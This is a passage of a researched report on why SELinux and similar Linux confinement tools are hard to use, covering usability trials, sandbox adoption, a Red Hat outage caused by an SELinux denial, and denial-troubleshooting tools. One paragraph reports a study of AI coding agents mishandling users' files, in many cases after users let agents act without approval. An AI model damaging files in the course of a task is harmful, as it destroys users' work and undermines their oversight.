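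Combinations of rules can also let the same person or program handle money and write the records that auditors check, which many organisations don't want. Jain, Sum and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Security Policy Analysis*, illustrate this with a two-rule policy that they say lets a process called `financial_process_t` do both. The printed rules never mention that process, and give the permissions to the types for the financial data and the audit log. The slip doesn't affect the argument, but it shows how easily an error can go unnoticed, even in two rules. Jain and colleagues consider manual inspection impractical for policies with thousands of rules.

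### Fitting a standard policy to a real server

Distributions supply a ready-made policy, so administrators don't have to start from nothing. Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a public body, published a guideline on building a secure web server with SELinux, based on a study with test subjects. The guideline concluded that administrators still faced a lot of work, because they had to find out what their applications needed and then either analyse and modify the standard policy or write a new one.

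This account comes from *TOMOYO Linux* (Harada, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2026), a translation of a September 2012 article. The guideline dates from 2003, before Red Hat included SELinux in its server product, so it predates most of the policies and tools that administrators use now. Harada and colleagues don't report how many people took part or how long the work took. Two of them had developed TOMOYO Linux, a rival to SELinux, so they had an interest in the result.

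Their explanation for the finding still applies. A standard policy is written for a standard environment, and the administrator's server differs from it. To adapt the policy or decide how to handle an error, the administrator has to understand rules that somebody else wrote for a different machine. TOMOYO instead shipped no ready-made policy and had administrators build one from a log of what their own programs did. In a 2007 trial on one organisation's web server, participants reportedly understood the system "in a very short time". The trial covered only file access, and nobody did the same job with SELinux for comparison.

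The policy's size may matter less to most administrators because they never write policy. Specialists at Red Hat and Fedora maintain the rules, while administrators set switches and correct file labels. Red Hat's old count was 158 switches and 262,796 rules, and a typical server needs only a handful of the switches. Turning on `httpd_enable_homedirs`, for example, would have fixed the home-directory denial described earlier. The maintainers also actively update the rules. On a single day in October 2025, the policy's changelog recorded new permissions for a database server, a Bluetooth manager, a location service and several other programs (Fedora, 2025).

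The reply works well for software that comes with the distribution and runs in the usual way, but less well when the policy lacks a necessary rule, which no switch or label can supply. This happens even with Red Hat's own packages. Red Hat's *RHBA 2025:20110* (2025), a policy update, lists several denials that affected virtual machines, including some that occurred when administrators attached or removed devices. One entry gives the two missing allow rules. Red Hat's *Rebase selinux-policy to the newest one available in Fedora 42* describes the underlying move to a newer Fedora policy with "many fixes and improvements". Until such an update arrives, an affected administrator has to write a local rule, relax enforcement or do without the feature. The distribution's maintainers may never supply a rule for a program that a company wrote itself.

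Switches are also less precise than rules. To publish one page from a home directory with a switch, an administrator has to give the web server access to home directories in general. A narrower fix is to relabel the file or write policy, and both require some knowledge of what the existing rules allow.

Some administrators end up with their own policies after making many small changes. In the DevConf.CZ talk *What Have I Modified in SELinux* (2025), a developer presented a tool that compares a machine's current policy with the one its packages installed and lists the differences. The talk's summary describes administrators who have lost track of changes they made to keep a "niche application" from crashing, and others who have inherited such changes, but it doesn't estimate how common this is. On those machines, the distribution's documentation no longer fully describes the policy in force,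 and the administrator has to work out which local rules are still needed.

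## What happened when people wrote policies in controlled trials

Few researchers have watched people write a policy for a program that comes without one. In the most thorough comparison, *Empowering End Users to Confine Their Own Applications* (2011), Schreuders, McGill and Payne of Murdoch University in Australia asked 39 people to confine the same two programs with three different systems. With SELinux, only 3 of the 31 people whose machines still started afterwards had a web browser that was both confined and working.

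### A browser and a Trojan horse

The participants were mainly information technology students, members of a Linux user group and members of a security association. Forty-six people started and seven left early. On a scale of one to seven, participants rated their computer skills at 5.8 on average and their knowledge of Linux at 3.5.

Every participant used SELinux, AppArmor and FBAC-LSM, a system the researchers had built, in random order. Each system ran in its own virtual machine. Before using each system, participants watched a video explaining how it worked and another showing someone use it to confine a text editor, and they received a printed script of that demonstration. They had about an hour per system and could ask for help, but could not search the internet.

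The first program was the Opera web browser. Participants had to let it browse, download files and chat over IRC (a text-chat system) while restricting it in case an attacker took it over. The second was KSirtet, a Tetris-like game supposedly from an unverified website. The researchers had turned it into a simulated Trojan horse (a malicious program posing as a harmless one). While the user played, it tried to read the system's encrypted passwords and private browser data, connect to the network and add itself to the programs that start at login.

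Afterwards the researchers checked whether each program still ran under the participant's policy. They then replaced the program with a test program that attempted sensitive actions, 23 for the browser and 29 for the game, and counted how many succeeded.

### How each system builds a policy

SELinux users started in the Policy Generator, a graphical tool where they entered the program's location, the network ports it used, some of its technical traits and any directories it managed. The tool produced only a skeleton policy in permissive mode. Users then ran the program and used command-line tools, including audit2allow, to turn the logged denials into rules. Finally, they had to edit a text file to make the domain enforcing, then compile and load the policy.

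AppArmor identifies files by their paths instead of by labels, and Novell, its maker at the time, promoted it as the easier system. Users named a program in a graphical wizard, then used it normally while AppArmor, in learning mode, recorded the program's actions. The wizard then showed them the resulting rules, some with a severity rating, and they allowed or denied each one.

FBAC-LSM users described what the program was for and did not need to run it first. FBAC stands for functionality-based application confinement, and a "functionality" is a ready-made bundle of rules for a feature such as "Web Browser" or "Game". The tool inspected the program's files and suggested functionalities, then the user chose among them and filled in details such as the download folder. For Opera, the tool suggested "Web Browser", but participants had to add "IRC Client" themselves. For the game KSirtet, it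 suggested both "Game" and "Network Game", although only "Game" was needed.

These bundles take a lot of expert work to prepare. *The Functionality-based Application Confinement Model* (Schreuders, Payne and McGill, 2013) describes 144 functionalities, developed by analysing 102 programs. Forty describe features a user would recognise, and most of the rest contain the underlying technical details. Only four of the programs needed permissions that the functionalities did not supply.

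### Results

After using each system, participants completed the System Usability Scale, a ten-question survey scored from 0 to 100. Published guidance treats scores below 50 as unacceptable and scores above 70 as passable. In an earlier trial, ten people gave Polaris, a Windows confinement tool designed to be easy to use, an average score of 44.2.

| | SELinux | AppArmor | FBAC-LSM |
|---|---|---|---|
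| Mean usability score | 34.6 | 54.9 | 70.2 |
| Browser policy enforced | 7 of 31 (23%) | 25 of 38 (66%) | 35 of 39 (90%) |
| Browser confined and running | 3 of 31 (10%) | 14 of 38 (37%) | 34 of 39 (87%) |
| Browser confined, running and able to chat | 1 of 31 (3%) | 8 of 38 (21%) | 19 of 39 (49%) |
| Mean time on both programs | 45 minutes | 29 minutes | 40 minutes |

Schreuders and colleagues report separately how many people put a browser policy into force and how many of those policies let the browser work. The third and fourth rows combine these results. The assignment included chat, so even with FBAC-LSM only about half of the participants did everything they had set out to do with the browser.

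Twenty-one of the 31 SELinux users had no policy for the Opera browser, and three more had one that was still permissive. Several were uncomfortable with typed commands, so they did only what they could in the graphical tool. Others forgot to edit the file that turned enforcement on. SELinux also often failed to log all the accesses Opera needed, and logging everything to fix this made the useful messages hard to find among unrelated ones.

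AppArmor's lower rate of enforcement was due to a default setting. Ten participants created a browser policy but left it in AppArmor's equivalent of permissive mode, probably without realising it, because exiting the wizard could leave the policy in that mode. FBAC-LSM enforced new policies automatically. If AppArmor had done the same, 35 of 38 people (92%) would have had an enforced browser policy, slightly more than with FBAC-LSM. For the game, the rate would have been 82% with both systems.

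Better defaults would not have improved the policies themselves. Of the 25 enforced AppArmor policies for Opera, 11 stopped the browser from running at all because participants had denied it something it needed.

Most of the AppArmor policies that participants enforced let a Trojan horse game read the file of encrypted passwords. Schreuders and colleagues put the share at 74%, but their appendix shows that this figure is 28 of all 38 machines, 11 of which had no enforced policy for the game. Even if all 11 of those are among the 28, at least 17 of the 27 enforced policies (63%) allowed the access. With FBAC-LSM, 2 of 32 enforced policies (6%) allowed it.

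On a normal Linux machine, ordinary permissions protect the password file, but the researchers had loosened them to test whether the participants' policies would protect it. Ordinary permissions do not stop a user's game from reading the same user's Firefox data, which may include saved passwords, and at least 11 of the 27 enforced AppArmor policies did not stop this either. Only two participants managed to enforce an SELinux policy for the game, and both policies let it read the password file.

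AppArmor did better with the browser, which behaved well while AppArmor was recording it. Among the 23 people who had enforced browser policies in both systems, AppArmor's policies left open an average of 4.7 of the 23 sensitive actions, compared with 7.8 for FBAC-LSM. But only 57% of those AppArmor policies let Opera run, compared with 96% of the FBAC-LSM ones. Part of FBAC-LSM's extra exposure came from a mistake in its "Web Browser" bundle, which let Opera read Firefox's files on 38 of the 39 machines. A mistake in a shared bundle affects everyone who uses it, but correcting the bundle can also fix the problem for all of them at once.

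### Weaknesses of the trial

The researchers had built the winning system, FBAC-LSM. It was the subject of Schreuders's doctoral thesis, *Functionality-based application confinement* (2012), which McGill and Payne supervised. To guard against bias, they randomised the order of the systems and did not tell participants who had made FBAC-LSM. They also asked four pilot participants to look for bias in the materials, and none of them found any. But the researchers chose the programs, the demonstrations and the list of sensitive actions. Opera and KSirtet are both among the 102 programs they analysed for their functionalities, and if they did that work before the trial, FBAC-LSM had an advantage with these two programs. Participants could also ask for help, and the researchers do not report how often they helped the users of each system.

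Seven SELinux machines froze at startup with an AVC message, apparently because participants had written rules that kept the system from starting. The researchers excluded these machines, along with one SELinux and one AppArmor machine that crashed for unclear reasons. Excluding the seven makes SELinux look better in the comparison, because a machine that no longer starts is a worse outcome than an unconfined browser. Counting them as failures lowers SELinux's success rate for the browser from 3 of 31 (10%) to 3 of 38 (8%).

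The SELinux results for the game, KSirtet, have almost no statistical value. Fedora shipped with rules for KSirtet, and those rules conflicted with any new policy and blocked none of the Trojan's attempts. The error message was so obscure that the researchers missed the problem during setup and in the pilot, and most participants missed it too. Twenty-two people therefore could not have succeeded, which left nine usable results.

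This problem also affects the overall risk scores, which count the sensitive actions left open across both programs, out of 52. The averages were 43 for SELinux, 30 for AppArmor and 14 for FBAC-LSM. Schreuders and colleagues say these scores come from the people who took part after the researchers fixed the conflict, which would be about nine people. With nine people and three systems, the Friedman test they used cannot give a value above 18, but they report 36.3. The analysis must have included at least 19 people, so some of them probably could not have confined the game with SELinux.

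The participants did not represent professional administrators. A few managed Linux systems or provided security services for a living, but the study gives no separate success rates for them. The software was also old: Fedora 11 and two early versions of openSUSE. openSUSE's Tumbleweed edition has since moved to SELinux, as discussed in LWN's *Comments on "OpenSUSE Tumbleweed switches to SELinux"* (2025).

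The most important limitation is that participants wrote policies from scratch, whereas most administrators use a ready-made one. The 10% success rate therefore doesn't predict how many people can run an ordinary web server under SELinux. It is more relevant to a company that needs to confine its own software. Schreuders and colleagues concluded that SELinux seemed better suited to system-wide policies that experts create and manage.

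A year later, Schreuders, McGill and Payne (2012), in *Towards usable application-oriented access controls*, analysed participants' comments for recurring themes and proposed changes to all three systems, including their own. One complaint was that the policies were complex. The proposals included clearer descriptions and documentation, and better integration with automation tools and the rest of the operating system. The comments help explain the trial's results but cannot independently confirm them, because they came from the same participants.

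### Seven experienced developers and a short program

*Playing in the Sandbox* (Alhindi and Hallett, 2025), a more recent trial, avoided two of these problems because its participants had experience and the researchers had no competing product in the test. It studied Seccomp, a Linux feature that limits which system calls a program can make. Unlike SELinux, Seccomp uses no labels, and the program's developer writes the restrictions into the program itself. But the developer has to do much the same work as a policy author, finding out what the program needs and allowing nothing else.

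Alhindi and Hallett recruited seven developers who had all used Seccomp before and paid each about $250 for an hour and a half. The developers had an hour to restrict a 115-line program that regularly checked whether a port on a remote server was open, wrote the result to a log and renamed the log when it got too long. They could use any documentation they liked.

Six of the participants produced a working sandbox, or restricted environment. They all blocked everything by default and tried to allow only what was necessary, but they disagreed about what that was. They allowed 9, 11, 11, 22, 26 and 27 system calls, and added between 19 and 298 lines of code. Alhindi and Hallett had expected little variation because the program was so simple.

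The two longest lists were too permissive. Their authors had run the program under strace, a tool that records system calls, and allowed every call it recorded, including 15 that the program did not need for its work. The program made many of these only while starting up. One of the 15 launches another program, so an attacker who took over the sandboxed program could have used it to run other software. The list of 22 had a better reason for its length. Its author wanted the program to work on other types of hardware, where the same operation can use a different call.

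One of the two pasted the strace output into ChatGPT and asked for a filter. The first version allowed everything by default, which the developer noticed and fixed. The next version stopped the program as soon as it tried to rename its log. The log had not grown long enough to need renaming during the recording, so the strace output did not include the rename call. The developer found the cause after a hint from the researchers, and took longer than anyone else who finished.

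The developer who failed had copied an example written in Seccomp's low-level filter language and spent the rest of the session trying to understand it. The others often could not match a system call to anything in the code. Two were puzzled by `lseek`, which changes the position in a file, until they worked out that it came from opening the log to append text. Seccomp killed another developer's program over a call that the kernel makes internally to resume an interrupted wait, and the developer could not reproduce the problem. Two looked only at normal operation and forgot to allow the call that the program needs to exit when something goes wrong.

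Some of the developers could have made their sandboxes stricter but chose not to. Seccomp can also check the details of a call, such as which file a program writes to, but only one participant used this feature. Others thought it unnecessary for such a program or expected the restrictions to break when someone changed the code. One called the finished sandbox "good enough" but had no confidence in it.

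Alhindi and Hallett acknowledge that seven people are too few for reliable percentages. The developers also knew that researchers were watching, which probably made them more careful than usual. The program was tiny and harmless, whereas a real application could have thousands of times as much code, and a developer might have an hour or less to sandbox it.

When asked to design a better system, several participants wanted broader permissions, such as file or network access, instead of rules for individual system calls. Two wanted to attach the restrictions to individual functions, so that each rule would be next to the code that needed it. *Threadbox* (2025) describes a sandbox that builds on this idea.

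### How rarely developers use these tools

The trial participants were unusual in already knowing Seccomp. In an earlier study, *Sandboxing Adoption in Open Source Ecosystems*, Alhindi and Hallett (2024) searched the source code of almost all the software packages for four operating systems, looking for calls to sandboxing features that developers can build into their programs. In Debian, a widely used Linux distribution, 406 of 59,893 packages (0.68%) used one directly, and 97 of those were versions of the Firefox browser. The share was 0.62% in Fedora and 0.14% in FreeBSD, a relative of Linux. Many more packages depended on a sandboxed one (17% in Debian and 37% in Fedora), but sometimes only for a minor function.

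These percentages show that developers rarely take on this work themselves, but they are not estimates of how much software runs confined. The search covered mainly C and C++ code, and the totals include packages that contain only documentation. A service confined by an SELinux policy would not count, because the policy is outside the service's code.

Difficulty explains only part of this. OpenBSD, another relative of Linux, has a much simpler mechanism called Pledge. A developer uses a line or two of code to name broad groups of permitted operations. One server program needed 549 lines of code for Seccomp but 96 for Pledge and its companion, Unveil, which restricts access to files. Yet only 1.48% of OpenBSD packages used either. Alhindi and Hallett point out that even with a simple mechanism, a developer has to know what the program does and may have to split it into separate processes.

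OpenBSD's developers, however, make a point of sandboxing the programs they maintain, which come with the system. Just after startup, 33 of OpenBSD's 36 running processes were sandboxed, compared with 16 of 137 on Fedora and 5 of 120 on Debian (again counting only restrictions in the programs' own code). Some Linux developers are thorough too. About four in five of the packages that used Seccomp also checked the details of system calls, which only one of the seven trial participants did.

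### Why vetting recorded rules fails

A learning mode records what a program does and uses the recording as a guide to what the program needs. The recording can miss necessary actions that did not happen at the time, such as renaming a long log, and can include actions the program should not be allowed to take later, such as launching other software. The person who reviews the rules is supposed to correct both kinds of error.

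Schreuders and colleagues note that if the program is trustworthy, the reviewer can usually approve everything and still get a policy that restricts the program if an attacker later takes it over. If the program is a Trojan horse, approving everything lets it do whatever it did during the recording, and the reviewer doesn't know which kind of program it is. Recording is also risky because the program normally runs without restrictions during it. Schreuders and colleagues warned participants about this, but few chose the safer method of building the policy under enforcement. The more experienced users who tried it still failed to restrict the Trojan horse.

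Some participants plainly weren't reading the rules and clicked "Allow" as fast as they could, which probably explains why AppArmor took the least time. But inattention cannot fully explain the results. Other participants tried to judge the rules and relied on the severity ratings, which many found ambiguous or missing. Those who noticed nothing suspicious included doctoral candidates, security professionals and Linux administrators. And the 11 AppArmor users whose policies stopped Opera had refused access that the browser needed.

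The Seccomp trial also suggests that lack of knowledge matters. Its participants were experienced, had at most a few dozen calls to consider and did not face a long series of prompts. Two still accepted every recorded call. One of them had tried to match the calls to the program's functions and concluded, "All of these seems necessary to me". Showing people fewer rules would therefore not be enough if they could not tell what each rule was for.

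Programmers who use AI coding agents face a similar task when an agent asks permission to run a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt did not make the consequences clear. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains. The reports don't show how often approval prevents harm, because people have little reason to report a problem that never happened.

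Experience may change how people supervise software more than how well they judge what to allow. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced users of the coding agent Claude Code more often turned on automatic approval but also more often interrupted the agent. A user can interrupt an agent after seeing it do something wrong, but SELinux and AppArmor users must decide on a rule before they know how the program will use it.

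The SELinux tools in the 2011 trial had no step for vetting rules, so anyone who wanted to refuse a rule had to find it in a text file and delete it. Schreuders and colleagues believe that most participants left the output of audit2allow unchanged, though they did not measure this.

FBAC-LSM users had to say what the program was for, which was easier than working out low-level rules. Participants still tended to accept its suggestions. Half of the enforced FBAC-LSM policies for the game allowed outgoing network connections, probably because people had kept the unnecessary "Network Game" suggestion. Similarly, 15 of the 34 working browsers could not chat, most likely because their users had not added "IRC Client". But the consequences were less serious, because a specialist had already decided what a network game could do. When a policy was enforced, the Trojan horse succeeded in an average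 of 6 of its 29 sensitive actions under FBAC-LSM and 14.5 under AppArmor.

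## Why a denial is hard to trace to its cause

The trial participants knew which security system they were working with. But an administrator whose web application stops working first has to discover that SELinux is involved, and the application's error message rarely mentions it.

### From the kernel to the error message

When the kernel refuses a request, it returns an error number to the program. A refusal by SELinux normally produces number 13, EACCES, which programs display as "Permission denied", but ordinary file permissions produce the same number. A related code, EPERM, appears as "Operation not permitted". *Making EPERM friendlier*, a 2013 LWN article, counted more than 3,000 places in the kernel source that return one of the two. The cause could be the file's permissions, a missing capability (one of the separate powers that make up root's authority in Linux), a seccomp filter,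 SELinux or something else, and the program cannot determine which.

The program then reports the error with its own message. In *SELinux Has a UI Problem*, Miller describes a routine update that stopped a web application from reaching its database. The application ran on Tomcat, a server for Java programs. Tomcat's log contained "The Network Adapter could not establish the connection" and, at the end, "Permission denied (connect failed)". Miller suspected the database, but test queries worked from both a workstation and the server itself, and nobody had locked the application's database account.

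The test on the server was misleading, probably because the targeted policy doesn't confine an administrator's commands. SELinux would have allowed Miller's query while blocking Tomcat's. Miller found the cause on the application vendor's support site. Red Hat Enterprise Linux 7.6 had introduced a switch, `tomcat_can_network_connect_db`, which was off. The vendor advised disabling SELinux, but Miller turned on the switch instead.

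This is one administrator's story and doesn't show how often such things happen. Miller had had similar trouble before, though, once spending hours changing file permissions before discovering the `httpd_enable_homedirs` switch. Klētnieks (2020), in *SElinux and its own error code?*, replied to a programmer who had lost about four hours to misleading messages from the Apache web server. The error code had misled the programmer, who thought SELinux should not reuse a code meant for ordinary permissions. Klētnieks correctly answered that it was a permission problem, whichever mechanism had refused the access.

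In 2013, Red Hat engineers tried to make denials easier to trace. Fedora's *Friendly EPERM* proposed adding the reason to the error message, for example that the web server's label did not permit it to read the password file, so that users would no longer resort to "blindly trying to disable SELinux". In *Friendlier EPERM*, Paris (2013) suggested that the kernel keep a small record of the latest denial for each program, including which mechanism was responsible and details such as the two labels involved.

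The main difficulty was matching the kernel's record to the right error. A library function may make one request, save its error code, make several more requests and then return the saved code. By the time the program prints a message, the record may describe a different request. Adding a new error code for SELinux was also impractical, because the POSIX standard for Unix-like systems specifies the codes and existing programs test for them. Smalley also worried that the record could reveal sensitive file details on systems with strict policies, and Paris offered to let administrators turn the feature off. The discussion stopped later that month.

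### Looking for the log entry

The full explanation goes to the audit log, which an administrator needs root access to search. *Troubleshooting Problems Related to SELinux*, a Fedora guide by McCabe, Walker and Boy last reviewed in 2023, recommends searching that log first and, if it contains nothing relevant, checking that the logging service is running. The administrator then checks the system journal and the kernel's messages, turns off the rules that suppress log entries, and tries again. If there is still no explanation, the guide recommends switching the whole machine to permissive mode and repeating the action. If the action still fails, SELinux is not the cause.

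That last test takes one command, whereas the earlier steps can take several searches and a policy rebuild, so someone in a hurry might start with it. If the test succeeds, the application is working but enforcement is off.

The log entry for a denial often gives a file's name without its directory, so an administrator who finds the entry may still not know which file was involved. In that case, McCabe and colleagues recommend turning on full-path auditing, then clearing the stored alerts and reproducing the failure.

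Sometimes there is no entry at all, because of a type of rule called `dontaudit`. It looks like an allow rule but grants nothing. It makes the kernel refuse an action without logging the refusal. Red Hat gives this example:

`dontaudit smbd_t squid_port_t : tcp_socket name_bind ;`

The rule applies when Samba tries to claim a network port that the policy reserves for Squid, a web proxy. Policy writers add such rules because programs and libraries often probe for access they don't need, and logging every attempt would fill the log with harmless denials. According to Gentoo's documentation, the policy's developers consider the suppressed denials cosmetic.

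The developers can't know how every machine is set up. If an administrator deliberately configures Samba to use one of Squid's ports, the kernel blocks the access without recording the denial in the audit log. The administrator might reasonably conclude that SELinux has nothing to do with the failure. audit2allow can't help, because it works from logged denials.

The command `semodule -DB` rebuilds the policy without its `dontaudit` rules, and `semodule -B` restores them. While the rules are removed, the log also records all the harmless denials, and Red Hat warns administrators not to allow everything they see there. Missing entries and the many harmless ones both hampered participants in the 2011 trial.

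### Red Hat's outage of February 2024

A complete and accurate log entry doesn't help if nobody looks for it. The faulty update that stopped Red Hat customers' machines from reporting to the company's Insights service produced such an entry. Horky, who described the incident at the FOSDEM conference in 2025, wrote the change that caused it and had become the component's technical lead a week before the trouble started.

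The program on customers' machines has two parts, the Client and Core. The Client is a small wrapper that starts the service and keeps Core up to date. Core collects the data, and Red Hat can publish a new version of it at any time, without waiting for an operating system release. Core is digitally signed, and the software checks the signature by running gpg, a standard encryption and signing tool.

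By default, gpg keeps its files in the user's home directory, so here it tried to use `/root/.gnupg`. A Red Hat ticket with log entries from April 2022, *insight-clients tries to create /root/.gnupg*, reported that this caused SELinux denials and suggested giving gpg a temporary directory instead. The change that caused the outage was therefore an attempt to stop earlier denials.

Horky's change consisted of 206 lines of Python, plus tests. It created a temporary directory, imported the keys into it, checked the signature and deleted the directory. Python puts temporary directories under `/tmp` by default, where this one received the type `insights_client_tmp_t`. gpg ran in its own domain, `gpg_t`, which had no permission to write to that type. The audit log entry began `avc: denied { write } for comm="gpg"` and gave the labels of the process and the directory, along with the directory's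 name (`tmp4o9mzj2x`) and class (`dir`).

The denial caused an unhandled error in Core. The error passed up to the Client, which exited, and the system marked the service as failed. The service was not configured to restart after a failure, and its settings had not changed since 2018. The team had known that a network glitch could make the service fail this way, but had prioritized problems that users were more likely to notice.

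| Date in 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
| Monday 12 February | Red Hat publishes the new Core |
| Tuesday 13 February | A server-side team finds that its own component, which depends on the Client, is broken |
| Wednesday 14 February | Red Hat releases a fix |
| Monday 19 February | More engineering groups discover the bug |
| Tuesday 20 February | Engineers hold the first emergency meeting, reproduce the failure and publish a support article |

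Red Hat had a fix a day after the first team noticed the problem, so the cause was not hard to find once someone looked. But the affected machines could not get the fix because the program that would have downloaded it was no longer running. Horky says in the summary of the talk that Red Hat could not repair the machines itself and had to work out which customers to contact. Insights deletes machines that stop reporting, along with their configurations, so the engineers paused the deletions. Representatives of several departments then met daily for three weeks.

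A year earlier, Huchchanavar (2023) had reported that an SELinux denial involving a different file made the same service fail, and that the portal removed affected machines after 14 days of inactivity.

Red Hat had by then begun exempting the Client from enforcement. Dupont's *Set insights_client_t SELinux module to permissive mode when installing* (2022) had asked for the installation package to make the Client's domain permissive. Pytela's *Make insights_client_t an unconfined domain* (2023) replaced this with an unconfined domain because the service needed access to all the programs and resources on a machine, which differed from one machine to the next. Neither exemption covered `gpg_t`, but a developer who knew only that the Client was exempt would have had little reason to expect a denial.

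Neither the manual nor the automated tests checked for SELinux denials, and the staging environments did not use the staging version of Core. The manual test may also have been misleading in the same way as Miller's database query, because the 2022 ticket reports that the original problem occurred when a system service or a web console started the Client, not when someone ran it by hand.

The team nearly caught the mistake. Horky had made a similar change to the Client, and a release build of the Client produced a denial the same week the team merged the Core change. The team reviewed the denial the following Monday and decided to reverse both changes, but the new Core was already in production.

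The eventual fix was to create the temporary directory somewhere gpg could write, which changes only one line in Horky's simplified version of the code. Red Hat also corrected the service's settings, starting with version 9.5 and the test version of 10, and the team built new integration tests. Horky recommends automatic checks for denials because a person who checks by hand will eventually miss something, but these checks were still at an early stage in 2025.

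The same software kept producing uninformative errors. Red Hat's *The insights-client service fails to start due to PermissionError* covers failures that began after another Core release in July 2024. The error, `Permission denied: 'S.gpg-agent'`, does not identify what refused the access. Red Hat's *insights-client cannot find core / execute during automatic registration* records that in August 2025 a tester working with a pre-release build got only "Core: not found". The policy change that Pytela (2025) wrote to resolve the ticket addresses a denial, not the missing file that the message suggests. SELinux had stopped gpg's background process from creating a socket, a file through which programs communicate, in a temporary directory.

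### Whether better messages lead to better fixes

The best evidence on what clearer messages achieve comes from *Improving Logging to Reduce Permission Over-Granting Mistakes* (Shen, Shan and Zhou, 2023). The study examined permission checks in server programs, such as whether a database user may change a table. It did not cover SELinux.

Researchers searched the source code of five programs for the places where access can fail and checked whether each one wrote to the log. With default settings, between 14.1% and 64.7% of these places logged nothing. The messages that were logged often left out who had been refused (the subject), what they had tried to do (the action) or what they had tried to do it to (the object).

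| Program | No message by default | No message even in debug mode | Messages without subject | Messages without action | Messages without object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apache (web server) | 35.4% | 29.8% | 88.7% | 21.7% | 15.7% |
| PostgreSQL (database) | 22.2% | 22.2% | 73.5% | 64.7% | 28.6% |
| Vsftpd (file transfer) | 14.1% | 14.1% | 96.7% | 32.7% | 75.4% |
| NFS-Ganesha (network file system) | 64.7% | 8.8% | 37.5% | 0% | 25.0% |
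| Proftpd (file transfer) | 43.2% | 33.4% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

These figures are shares of the places in the code that can refuse access, and some of those places refuse it far more often than others. A program that doesn't log denials in many places could still log most of the denials its users encounter. NFS-Ganesha's figure is high mostly because its default settings omit some messages. To see them, an administrator has to know they exist, restart the program in debug mode and reproduce the problem.

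Shen and colleagues built SECLOG, a tool that analyses a program's source code to find places where the program refuses access without logging it, and the variables that determine each refusal. Developers still have to turn the variables into readable messages. The researchers submitted 114 new or improved messages to the developers of the programs they tested, and the developers had accepted 70 by publication.

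The researchers then recruited 32 professionals with experience of managing servers and randomly divided them into two groups of 16. Each participant had up to 30 minutes to solve each of six real access problems, three in Vsftpd and three in PostgreSQL. One group saw the original messages, and the other saw messages with SECLOG's additional information.

The researchers were particularly interested in over-granting, or fixing a denial by allowing more access than the task needs. The group with the original messages did this in 27 of 96 attempts and ran out of time in 18. The group with the improved messages over-granted once and finished every task. Among the secure solutions, the improved messages cut the average time by 64.2%. The true saving was probably larger, because the researchers counted unfinished tasks as taking 30 minutes.

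In one PostgreSQL problem, a user needed the uncommon privilege `REFERENCES` to link one table to another, but the original message gave only a general refusal. Of the participants who saw that message, some tried other privileges at random, and half ended up granting the user every privilege on the table, including the right to delete data. Nobody who saw the improved message did so. In a Vsftpd problem, the original message correctly stated that a configuration file had the wrong owner but did not identify the file. Nine of the 16 participants ran out of time, many after looking in the wrong file.

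The size of the effect depends on the six problems the researchers chose, and they were testing their own tool. Participants also read the relevant sections of the manual and solved a practice problem beforehand, so they knew what sort of fault to expect and didn't need the step that had taken Miller the most time.

SELinux's log would do well by the study's standard because every AVC message already includes the subject, action and object, so adding those details can't be the remedy. But the study's findings about places where programs log nothing do apply to SELinux, because in some of those places the program is requesting a file from the kernel. The web server Cherokee, for instance, logged nothing when it could not open a directory. If SELinux blocks such a request, the program's own log won't show it.

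The trial's results apply less directly to SELinux. Its improved messages appeared where participants were already looking and could identify the setting to change, such as Vsftpd's `deny_file`. An AVC message is in a separate log and contains two types but not the switch or label that needs correcting. The risk of over-granting also differs. Administrators don't have to grant everything, because audit2allow produces a rule for the exact permission that was missing, but that rule covers every object of that type. The trial therefore supports putting the cause in the program's own log and identifying the setting responsible, but it gives little reason to think that a more detailed AVC message would help.

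### Tools that interpret denials

Two tools are meant to help administrators work out from a denial's labels which setting caused it. The first, setroubleshoot, runs in the background on Red Hat and Fedora systems that have it installed. It turns each denial into a sentence such as "SELinux is preventing httpd from getattr access" and writes it to the system log, along with a command that displays suggested fixes.

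For a web page that has Samba's file type by mistake, the Red Hat guide shows three suggestions. The first, which is the correct one, is to restore the file's default label, and it has a "confidence" of 92.2. The second, at 7.83, is to relabel the file as public content. The third, at 1.41, is to report a bug if the web server should have this access, and to generate a rule with audit2allow in the meantime.

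McCabe and colleagues consider the suggestions usually right but urge caution when the tool recommends audit2allow. They advise first checking the file's label, then checking whether someone has changed the service's configuration without making the matching change in SELinux.

The confidence figures are easy to misread. The three above add up to more than 100, so they can't be the probabilities of three competing explanations. The riskiest advice can also get the highest score. Red Hat's *Basic SELinux Troubleshooting in CLI* includes a denial in which the password program tried to write to a file in a user's home directory. The last-resort suggestion, a new allow rule, has a confidence of 100, apparently because no other suggestion matched.

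McCabe and colleagues show a very similar denial, in which the password program tried to write to a file in root's home directory. This time the top suggestion, at 86.2, is a `dontaudit` rule. Following the top suggestion would give the password program more access in the first case and hide the denial in the second. The right choice depends on whether the program was supposed to write to the file, which an administrator can't tell from the log. If it was, the `dontaudit` rule would leave the fault in place and hide the evidence from the next person who investigates.

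setroubleshoot can give the same score to suggestions that allow different amounts of access. In another of Red Hat's examples, SELinux stopped a browser plugin from connecting to a video service, and setroubleshoot scored two switches at 9.19. One was specifically for that service, and the other allowed browser plugins to connect to the network. setroubleshoot can also give advice that users can't follow, as Malik (2017) found when it referred them to a manual page that was not installed.

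The other tool, audit2why, is equivalent to `audit2allow -w`. It gives a short reason for each denial, such as a missing rule or an on/off policy setting with the wrong value. In the Red Hat guide's example, the program certwatch could not write to a directory of type `var_t`, and audit2why reported a missing allow rule. This was correct, but the real problem may have been the directory's label, since `var_t` is a general type shared by many unrelated directories. The suggested rule would let certwatch write to every directory of that type. Red Hat tells readers not to use the example on a real system.

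audit2why can also be wrong about the machine's current state. Vanhorn (2017), in *weird SELinux denial*, reported that the tool blamed a switch called `allow_ypbind` and recommended turning it on. The switch controls support for NIS, a system for sharing account information between machines. Vanhorn later explained that it had already been on and that NIS had been working, yet the denial had apparently still occurred.

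Neither tool would likely have found the fix for the Insights outage. audit2allow would have produced a rule allowing gpg to write to the Client's temporary directories, and gpg would then have needed further permissions to create files there. The fix was to change the program's code to use a different directory.

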